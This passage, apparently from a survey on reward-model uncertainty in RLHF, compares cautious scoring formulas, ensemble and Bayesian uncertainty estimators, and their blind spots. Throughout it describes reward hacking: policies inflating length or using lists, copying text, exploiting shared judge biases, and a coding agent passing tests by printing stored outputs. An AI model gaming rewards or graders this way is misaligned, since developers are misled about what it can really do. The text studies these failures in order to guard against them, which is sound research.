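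The choice between these formulas matters less when the scores are normally distributed. For the worst 5%, the quantile is then the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, under normality, an investor who must reach a given expected return will choose the same portfolio whether they minimise VaR, CVaR or the variance, provided that the return requirement is binding. The choice matters more when the disagreement between reward models is lopsided, for instance when an answer exploits most of the models but not all.

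### Two weaknesses of the variance penalty

A variance penalty counts unusually high scores as uncertainty, just as it does unusually low ones. Suppose one of the ten models raised its score for the plain answer from 0.9 to 5. The mean would rise to 1.31, but the mean minus half the variance would fall to 0.55, even though no model had lowered its score.

Majumdar and Pavone consider this kind of result unreasonable. In their example, a robot that penalises variance rejects a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the circumstances, in favour of one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The objection is weaker for reward models, since one very high score among ten may be a sign that the answer exploits the model that gave it. But the minimum and the CVaR of the worst 40% guard against this without a variance penalty, because both stay at 0.9 and the high score doesn't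 help the answer.

The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean, the minimum, the quantile and CVaR, but quadruples the variance. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the suspect answer's score would fall from 0.68 to −0.08, while the plain answer's would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. A penalty weight that works for one ensemble may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another. Entropic risk has the same problem unless $\beta$ is rescaled along with the scores. Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

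### An adversary who pays to lower the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that entropic risk connects all three of the formulas that Coste and colleagues compared. They imagine an adversary who wants to make an answer look bad. The agent believes that model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. The adversary may replace these probabilities with any others, $q_i$, but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

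$$S = \min_q \Big\{\sum_i q_i R_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big\}.$$

The probabilities $q_i$ must sum to one, so at the minimum the adversary cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one model to another. This means that the derivative of the total with respect to $q_i$ is the same number $c$ for every model:

$$R_i + \beta\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \beta = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-R_i/\beta}}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-R_j/\beta}.$$

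It follows that $\beta\log(q_i/p_i) = -R_i - \beta\log C$. Averaging this over $q$ gives the adversary's payment, $-\sum_i q_i R_i - \beta \log C$. Adding the expected reward $\sum_i q_i R_i$ cancels the first term and leaves

$$S = -\beta\log C = -\beta\log\sum_i p_i\, e^{-R_i/\beta},$$

which is the entropic score. For the suspect answer at $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the probability that the low-scoring models are right from 20% to 83%. This lowers the expected reward to −0.50 at a cost of 0.93, for a total of 0.43.

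If $\beta$ is very large, any change is too expensive, the adversary leaves the probabilities alone, and the score is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. Between these limits, the score can be expanded as

$$S = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided they are. For a normal distribution, $\kappa_3$ and all later terms are zero. What remains is exactly the variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues set this $\beta$ equal to the KL weight used in training, although they acknowledge that the two numbers do different jobs and need not be equal.

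The ten scores in the example are far from normal, so the variance penalty only approximates the entropic score:

| $\beta$ | Entropic score | Mean minus variance/$2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At $\beta = 1$ the variance penalty is too mild, because it misses the fact that the outlying scores are all low. At $\beta = 0.25$ it gives −1.48, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models. No set of probabilities on these models could produce an average below −1, so the ensemble offers no justification for such a low score. The same thing happens for any $\beta$ below 0.3. (These figures divide by $k$ in the variance, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by $k-1$, which makes the last figure −1.8.)

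Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. With few models, the exact formula tends to give scores that are too high on average, and at small $\beta$ a single low score can dominate it. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models. No formula can help when none of the models gives a bad answer a low score. If the developers had trained only five of the ten models, there would be a 22% chance of leaving out both low-scoring ones, and every formula would then score the suspect answer at 2.

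CVaR also corresponds to an adversary, but instead of facing a penalty, this one can multiply each model's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it can raise the low-scoring models' total probability from 20% to 50%, which gives a score of $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$. Majumdar and Pavone describe the general result that every risk measure in a class called *coherent* equals the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions.

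### When uncertainty raises the score

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that rewards uncertainty. It treats the choice of an answer as a problem of inference. Suppose an answer with reward $r$ counts as a success with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. The agent starts from the reference policy and asks which answers are likely, given that the answer was a success. When the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the chance of success over the possible rewards:

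$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Comparing this with the solution of ordinary KL-regularised training, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, shows that the uncertain reward acts like a single score of

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which is never below the mean. For the suspect answer at $\beta = 1$ it is 1.79, compared with a mean of 1.4. If the rewards are normally distributed, it is the mean *plus* $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

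Replacing the adversary with a helper who raises the reward, subject to the same penalty, would give the same formula. The pessimistic derivation assumes that the agent's beliefs may be wrong in the most harmful direction, while the optimistic one treats them as correct. Hahami and colleagues say that, under this model of success, the optimistic score is the right one for an agent with no concern for robustness.

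However, even an agent that trusts the beliefs should use the plain mean, without the bonus, if it maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. The bonus arises because the inference averages $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $r$, which gives a small chance of a very high reward more weight than it has in the expected reward. Optimising against a faulty reward model with this bonus would favour the answers whose scores are most uncertain.

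### Uncertain rewards and unlucky outcomes

A risk measure can be applied to any collection of numbers, so two methods that both maximise CVaR may protect against different things. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use one fixed reward model. For each prompt, they maximise the average KL-penalised score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the answers the policy might produce, so their method is cautious about aleatoric uncertainty. Brown and colleagues calculate a policy's expected return under each possible reward function and maximise the average of the worst of these returns, so their method is cautious about epistemic uncertainty.

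Suppose a policy always gives the suspect answer, and the fixed reward model is the mean of the ten reward models. The policy scores 1.4 every time, so CVaR over sampled answers is also 1.4 for every $\alpha$ and does not penalize the suspect answer. CVaR over the ten reward models, with $\alpha = 0.4$, lowers the score to 0.5.

Now suppose another policy gives one answer 95% of the time, which all ten models score at 2, and a different answer 5% of the time, which they all score at −10. Its expected score is 1.4 under every model, so CVaR over reward models is 1.4 for every $\alpha$. CVaR over the worst 5% of sampled answers is −10.

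Caution about sampled answers can make rare harmful outputs less likely if the reward model gives those outputs low scores. Answers that exploit the reward model get high scores, so they are not among the low-scoring answers that this caution targets.

Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so good answers to most prompts can make up for a few prompts where all the answers are bad. A developer who wants to guard against this would have to apply the risk measure across prompts as well.

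### Caution about each answer or about the whole policy

Even when the uncertainty is about the reward function, developers can apply a risk measure at two points. They can calculate a cautious score for every answer and average these scores over the policy's answers. Alternatively, they can average each model's scores over the policy's answers and apply the risk measure once, to the resulting averages. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes versions of both. Caution about each answer is never the less pessimistic of the two. For the minimum,

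$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min_i R_i(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_i(x,y)\big].$$

An answer's lowest score across the models is no higher than its score from any one model. The average of these lowest scores over all answers is therefore no higher than the lowest of the models' average scores. CVaR, entropic risk and the variance penalty follow the same pattern: applying them to each answer and then averaging gives a result no higher than applying them to the models' average scores. The quantile can break this pattern.

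The gap can be large. Suppose there are five equally common prompts, and the policy gives each one a suspect answer that eight models score at 2 and two models score at −1. If a different pair of models gives the low scores each time, every model gives the policy an average of $(4 \times 2 - 1)/5 = 1.4$. The minimum for the whole policy is then 1.4, which is higher than the 0.9 that plain answers get. Taking the minimum for each prompt and then averaging gives −1. If the same two models gave the low scores on all five prompts, both calculations would give −1.

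Caution about the whole policy is appropriate if one of the ten models is right on every prompt. The policy's true average reward would then be 1.4, with one bad answer in five. Caution about each answer also covers the case where different models are right on different prompts, so that all five answers could be bad. Hahami and colleagues' derivation allows for this case because its adversary can choose new probabilities for every answer. Caution about each answer also makes sense for a designer who thinks that four good answers cannot make up for one dangerous one.

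A separate score for each answer is simpler to use, since it can replace the ordinary reward in best-of-n or PPO. Caution about the whole policy requires the training process to keep finding the least favourable reward function as the policy changes. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, make this practical by assuming that the uncertainty lies only in the reward model's last layer. As in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the score is then a weighted sum of features, $e(x,y)$, and the true weights lie in a region around the estimate. If that region has size $b$, the two kinds of caution subtract

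$$b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\lVert e(x,y)\rVert\big] \quad\text{(each answer)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_\pi[e(x,y)]\big\rVert \quad\text{(whole policy)}.$$

The length $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ gives more weight to features that the preference data covers poorly. The length of an average is never greater than the average length, so the penalty for the whole policy is never larger than the average of the penalties for each prompt. It can be much smaller if unfamiliar features on different prompts point in opposite directions and cancel.

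Zhang and colleagues also subtract the reward of some acceptable reference answers, so that the adversary finds the weights that make the policy look worst compared with those answers. They compared their method with one that penalizes each answer separately, using the same uncertainty estimate for both. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the whole-policy method's summaries on 67 of 100 prompts and the per-answer method's on 30. On 200 dialogue prompts, the figures were 36% and 24.5%, with ties on the rest. Much of this advantage may come from the reference answers, because the full method also beat a version without them on summaries, by 74 to 17. The comparison with the per-answer method therefore does not isolate the effect of applying caution to the whole policy.

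Agents that act over many steps face a similar choice. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting a penalty at every step can rule out good policies. They instead apply pessimism once, to the value of the starting state, by taking the lowest value among the functions that satisfy the equations linking each state's value to the next. When values are linear in $d$ features and there are only a few actions, their guarantee needs less data than an earlier penalty-based one by a factor of order $d$.

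When the risk comes from chance outcomes, applying CVaR only at the start can produce inconsistent judgements. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a plan looks too risky at the outset but acceptable from every state the first step could lead to. Applying a risk measure to each step, working backwards from the end, removes the inconsistency, but the result is harder to interpret than the average of the worst outcomes.

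## How reward uncertainty is estimated, and the errors it misses

Every formula for a cautious score needs an estimate of how wrong the reward model might be about a particular answer. An estimator takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $\hat r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which combine into a cautious score such as $\hat r - \lambda u$. The guarantee for cautious training depends on $\lambda u$ being at least as large as the reward model's error on every answer the policy could reach.

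### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers most often use an ensemble, with the members' mean score as $\hat r$ and their standard deviation (with $k-1$ in the denominator for $k$ models) as $u$. The members need some source of variety, or they would all give the same scores. In a *fine-tuning ensemble*, the members start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the random seed for the later training, which sets, for example, the initial weights of the output layer. Researchers can also vary the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly chose whether to include each comparison in each member's training data, so that every member learned from a different half of the dataset.

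In a *pretraining ensemble*, each member starts from its own language model, pretrained with a separate seed. This takes much more compute, but the members have less in common.

Some methods use less compute by keeping a single language model and varying a small part of it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators, describes three of them. Developers can train several small output networks, or heads, on the internal features of one frozen model. They can train several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the model. Or they can use dropout, switching off random parts of the model on each pass and treating the resulting scores as an ensemble. Heads on a frozen model cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one if the model represents both by the same features, so the heads will disagree no more about the bad answer than about the good one.

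### Putting the scores on a common scale

Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding any constant $C(x)$ to all of a reward model's scores for prompt $x$ leaves its fit to the comparisons unchanged. Different models may learn different constants, so models that agree on every score difference can still appear to disagree.

Suppose one model scores two answers at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 11 and 10. Both score the first answer one point higher than the second, but the standard deviation is about 7 for each answer. Taking the minimum also fails, because it always equals the first model's score and the ensemble behaves like that model alone. The mean still ranks the answers correctly, because the second model's extra 10 points raise both means by the same amount.

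Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2.$$

This penalty pulls the two scores towards values that sum to zero. In the example, both models would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial but often overlooked step. Reward models that learn from absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not need it because the labels fix the scale.

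Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale the scores after training by subtracting each model's average score and dividing by a scale factor, using held-out answers. This aligns the models' scores overall, but each model's scores may still be shifted by its own constant on a particular prompt. They also warn that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself justify adding or averaging them across models.

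### A Bayesian last layer

Like Zhang and colleagues' method, a Bayesian last layer keeps the features $z(x,y)$ fixed and places all the uncertainty in the weights $\theta$ of the final sum, $r = \theta^\top z$. It estimates a probability distribution over these weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* describes, the weights start with a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/\nu$. After training, their distribution is approximately normal around the best-fitting weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$:

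$$H = \nu I + \sum_j w_j\, d_j d_j^\top, \qquad d_j = z(x_j,y_{w,j}) - z(x_j,y_{l,j}), \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Each comparison $j$ reduces the uncertainty about the features on which its two answers differ. The factor $w_j$ is largest when the model rates the answers about equally. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping this factor, so updating the matrix takes less computation.

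For example, suppose the model has one feature for accuracy and one for list formatting. The dataset has 100 comparisons, and in each the two answers differ by one unit of accuracy and not at all in formatting. With $\nu = 1$ and $w_j = 1$, the matrix $H$ is diagonal, with entries of 101 for accuracy and 1 for formatting. The uncertainty is about 0.1 for an answer with one unit of accuracy, 1 for an answer with one unit of formatting, and 3 for an answer with three units of formatting. The penalty therefore grows as the policy moves along a feature that never varied in the comparisons.

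Features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic, cause a version of the common-scale problem. They are the same for both answers in a comparison, so they cancel in $d_j$ and the data never reduce the uncertainty about their weights. These features can then dominate $u$, even though they are irrelevant to the choice between answers. Subtracting the features of a reference answer to the same prompt removes them.

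A Bayesian last layer also takes little computation. Hahami and colleagues point out that it needs only one pass through the network, plus a matrix calculation whose number of operations grows with the square of the number of features. An ensemble of five full models needs five passes.

### Models that predict a distribution of rewards

A reward model can also output a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains such a model on absolute ratings of answers. For a rating $y$ and an estimate $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the training loss is

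$$\tau\,(y - q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q - y) \ \text{ if } y < q.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best estimate is a value that only about 10% of ratings fall below.

Dorka uses features from a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters to estimate 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. A second network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight in the final distribution. For cautious training, Dorka maximises the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted rewards, which ranks answers in the same order as the entropic score.

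In Dorka's experiment, a policy that maximised this cautious objective had higher rewards at the 5% to 25% quantiles than a policy that maximised the mean, and a similar average reward. But the same reward model supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so the result shows that training can raise the lower part of a predicted distribution, not that it protects against errors in the prediction.

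Dorka also says that the method models aleatoric uncertainty. If half of the raters love a joke and half find it offensive, the predicted distribution should be wide, and further ratings will not narrow it. But the model may predict a narrow range of high rewards for a nonsensical answer unlike any in the training data, because nothing in the training loss requires wide predictions for unfamiliar answers.

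*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) generalises the Bradley–Terry model to give each answer a reward distribution, and calculates uncertainty from the overlap between distributions. It reports better recognition of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty than earlier models of this type, and less reward hacking when the policy is penalised for uncertainty. Such a model still has to extrapolate its uncertainty estimates to unfamiliar answers, just as it extrapolates rewards.

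### Distance from familiar answers

Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, first train a reward model to compress each answer into a small set of features. The training objective rewards features that predict which answer people prefer and penalises other information about the answer. Miao and colleagues then collect the features of answers from the reference policy, calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measure the distance of a new answer's features $s$ from them:

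$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the familiar answers vary little. It has the same form as the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer, but it is large where the reference policy's answers rarely fall rather than where annotators' comparisons are uninformative. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward during reinforcement learning.

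Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from the reference answers than other answers did. This pattern appeared only in the compressed features, not in those of a standard reward model, so the distance is useful only if the features are suitable. GPT-4 was looking for common types of reward hacking, and both it and the distance measure might miss an unfamiliar type.

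When GPT-4 compared answers to helpfulness prompts with Llama 2, the distance-penalised policy won 50.9% of comparisons and lost 13.6% against a policy trained on the average of an ensemble. The policy without the distance penalty won 49.2% and lost 15.3% against the same ensemble policy, so most of the advantage came from the compressed features. The penalty made more difference on harmlessness prompts, where the penalised policy won 39.2% of comparisons with the unpenalised one and lost 16.3%.

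A distance penalty cannot distinguish new ways to exploit the reward model from new ways to write a good answer, so it discourages both. The KL penalty does the same, but a distance penalty allows changes in wording that do not change the features.

### How well uncertainty tracks error

*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on a benchmark of human preferences. Its main measure raises an estimator's score for confidence in correct rankings of answer pairs and lowers it for confidence in wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but scored below an ensemble of heads on one training dataset. The size of the language model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of estimator. Larger models tended to be overconfident.

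These tests used a fixed benchmark and involved no reinforcement learning. An estimator that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on the unusual answers that optimisation produces.

Gleave and Irving found problems with ensembles' uncertainty estimates even on ordinary answers. They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries, using language models with between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. If an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate, they should help identify the most informative comparisons for people to label. But reward models trained on 4,096 comparisons selected using these estimates were no more accurate than those trained on randomly selected comparisons.

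To find out why, Gleave and Irving created a setting in which they knew the right answer. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a smaller set of labels drawn from those predictions. For each pair of summaries, they compared the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variance in error.

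The ensemble's overall predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When it predicted that people would prefer one summary 70% of the time, they did so about 70% of the time. Good calibration on average therefore does not show that an ensemble can identify the answers it misjudges. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

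### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

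The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on the Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points), 69.2% on the assistant task (0.6) and 91.3% on consistency (0.5).

The reward models differed much more when choosing among a policy's answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate it. Models with other pretraining seeds gave it much lower scores, and this gap did not shrink with larger models.

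During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five answers to each prompt and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. This is encouraging for pessimism, which relies on disagreement growing as the policy's outputs move away from the reward models' training data.

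They then built ensembles of five reward models. On the Reddit task with the largest reward models, best-of-n selection using the mean score of a pretraining ensemble produced a summary that beat the reference policy's in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. Compared with the single model, the pretraining ensemble cut the share of losing summaries by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%.

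These figures come from the judgments of a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, also rated pretraining ensembles highest on the Reddit task. On the assistant task, it rated both types of ensemble above single models, but its ratings of the two types did not differ significantly.

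Most of the gain came from averaging the reward models' scores. The mean was usually the best option or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. These results support cautious scores less strongly than those Coste and colleagues obtained with synthetic labels.

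Reinforcement learning moved the policies further from the reference policy than best-of-n did. Some of them showed clear reward hacking, with the score from the larger T5 model falling while the training objective rose. This was most common with single reward models and least common with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more hacking than evaluation with the T5 judge, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can miss errors it shares with them.

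### Failures on which the members agreed

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that a pretraining ensemble failed to prevent. They trained a policy on the ensemble's mean reward and compared it with policies trained on each member alone.

On the assistant task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists by the end of training. Training against a single member gave the same result for three of the five members. Only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists, and the rate was about the same for preferred and rejected answers, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour lists.

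On the Reddit task, the ensemble-trained policy's summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and optimisation greatly amplified these preferences. On the consistency task, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Every reward model in the ensemble had this effect.

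These experiments averaged the members' rewards, so they do not directly test a penalty for disagreement. But such a penalty works only if the members disagree more about bad answers than about good ones, and here they mostly rewarded the same flaws.

### Why an ensemble can be confident far from its data

Ensembles often estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between two predictions but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

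Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. They learned this from pairs of answers that differed by about 100 words, where the longer one was usually better. People stop preferring longer answers after 300 extra words, but the data contain no answers that long. At 100 extra words, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. At 1,000 extra words, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. Because both grow tenfold, the cautious score with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 2$ rises from 0.8 to 8, and the agent still writes the longest answer it can. Only a weight above 10 would prevent this.

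An ensemble looks even more certain if researchers measure disagreement in predicted preferences, as Gleave and Irving did. When one answer is 100 words longer than the other, the three models predict that people will prefer the longer one 71%, 73% and 75% of the time. When it is 1,000 words longer, all three predictions exceed 99.9%, so the measured disagreement falls to almost zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness, and recommend estimators that account for how far an answer is from the preference data. In the example, an estimator that measured this distance could assign a large uncertainty to the longest answer, because the data contained no answers of that length, whatever the three models predicted.

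### What averaging can and cannot remove

Ensembles work well when their members make independent errors. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in a small simulated world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent should stay in the inner room. The agent that collected the training data mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little information about the outer room.

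McKinney and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Single reward networks sometimes gave states in the outer room very high scores by accident. Some new agents pursued these false rewards and earned a true reward close to zero. Averaging five networks lowered the false rewards, and in all 20 runs with the average, the new agent did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data.

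Each network in this experiment received only a label for the current state, so its score for an unvisited state probably depended mostly on its random initial weights, which differed between networks. Language reward models extrapolate from features they learned in pretraining, so their errors are much more likely to coincide.

Afrin and Shihab describe the effect of such coincidences with a simple formula. Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. After the models are on a common scale, the error of their mean has variance

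$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\Big),$$

while the expected variance of the scores around their mean, which is the visible disagreement, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho).$$

For five models and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Visible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

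The last two columns always add up to $\sigma^2$. Disagreement between models measures the part of the error that averaging tends to cancel, but it doesn't detect the shared part that remains in the mean. Adding models helps little if their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even 100 models are equivalent to slightly less than two.

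Disagreement can still be useful if the errors that ensemble members share tend to be large when their individual errors are large. An unfamiliar answer may cause both kinds of error, in which case disagreement also helps identify the shared ones. A disagreement penalty on the ensemble's mean depends on this connection, and Gleave and Irving's weak correlations suggest that it can be loose.

Optimisation can also exploit the ensemble more when its models share errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean score of the best-of-n answer exceeds its true reward by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, if the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution. Here $v$ bounds the spread of the mean's error, and the limit excludes any constant error that applies to every answer. If $v$ equals the variance in the table, the limit for 1,000 samples is $1.7\sigma$ when the five models'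 errors are independent and $3.6\sigma$ when their correlation is 0.9.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. They treat each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure might produce. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over all those possible models, $R_k$ the average of the $k$ models in the ensemble, and $\pi_r$ the exact KL-regularised policy for reward $r$. Then, for bounded rewards,

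$$J(\pi_{R_k}) \to J(\pi_{\bar r}) \quad \text{at a rate of } 1/\sqrt{k},$$

where $J$ is again the average true reward. If the training procedure is unbiased, so that $\bar r$ equals the true reward, the ensemble's policy becomes as good as one trained on the true reward. If the procedure tends to overrate lists, $\bar r$ overrates them too, and a larger ensemble only converges more closely on that mistake.

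The proof first shows that the average of $k$ independent draws typically differs from $\bar r$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. It then shows that two rewards produce policies whose true rewards differ by at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards. That constant can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the rewards, which is about five billion when $M = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The theorem therefore shows what a growing ensemble converges to, but gives only a weak guarantee for an ensemble of five or ten. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments with ensembles, and their theorem covers the mean without a penalty for disagreement.

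### Errors that cause no disagreement

Biased human judgements can mislead every member of an ensemble, even a pretraining ensemble. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries but produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. That project's researchers blamed time pressure, which seems to have led annotators to favour copied text as a quick way to choose an accurate summary. Reward models trained on such labels will all give copied text high scores, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low.

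A Bayesian last layer can give an equally low uncertainty estimate. If it drops the factor $w_j$, as *RewardUQ* does, its matrix $H$ depends only on which answers the annotators compared, not on which ones they chose. Reversing every choice in the dataset would therefore leave $u$ unchanged for every answer, provided the features stayed the same. A distance penalty might discourage copying if the reference policy rarely copies, but it would discourage a rare improvement just as much.

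Automatic judges can share biases too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with other language models evaluating its solutions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write solutions in ways that all the evaluators rated highly.

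Damage of this kind may not show up in general tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that learned to exploit the biases of automatic judges. These models did worse than cleanly trained models on benchmarks for the tasks they had trained on, but some showed almost no decline on Arena-Hard, a general test of chatbot quality.

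Some graders involve no learned judgement. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader runs the program on three particular lists. A program that only prints three stored correct outputs will pass, as will one that really sorts. The pass result is correct, and rerunning the grader will not change it. The grader also has no fitted weights that could differ between members of an ensemble, so its measured uncertainty is zero. But it is still uncertain whether a program that passes these tests can sort other lists. Developers could estimate part of this uncertainty by writing several independent sets of tests and checking whether a program passes all of them.

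Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Write judge $i$'s score as the true reward $q$ plus an error $e_i$. For any function $h$ of the prompt and answer,

$$R_i = q + e_i = (q + h) + (e_i - h).$$

The same scores could therefore come from a different true reward, $q + h$, with different errors. If five reward models all give lists an extra point, people may like lists or the models may all be wrong, and the scores would be the same either way.

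Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as careful human review or a judge of a different kind, which will contain errors of its own. If researchers measure the reward models' errors against a single noisy judge, the judge's noise affects every measurement in the same way and looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges solve this problem, provided that the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. For each answer, researchers calculate the reward models' errors once against each judge. The covariance between the two sets of results recovers the true error covariance, including the shared part, because the judges' noise cancels on average. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing judges that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate language model, since two closely related language models may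 make the same mistakes.

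## Planning with many candidate reward functions

An ensemble contains a handful of reward models, and its uncertainty estimate depends on how those models happen to extrapolate. Some methods for robots and game-playing agents instead consider thousands of candidate reward functions and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is, given the evidence. If the evidence contains no information about a feature of the environment, some probable candidates will reward it and others will penalise it, so the uncertainty stays large. The agent then looks for a policy that does acceptably even under the worst candidates.

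### The designer's reward as evidence

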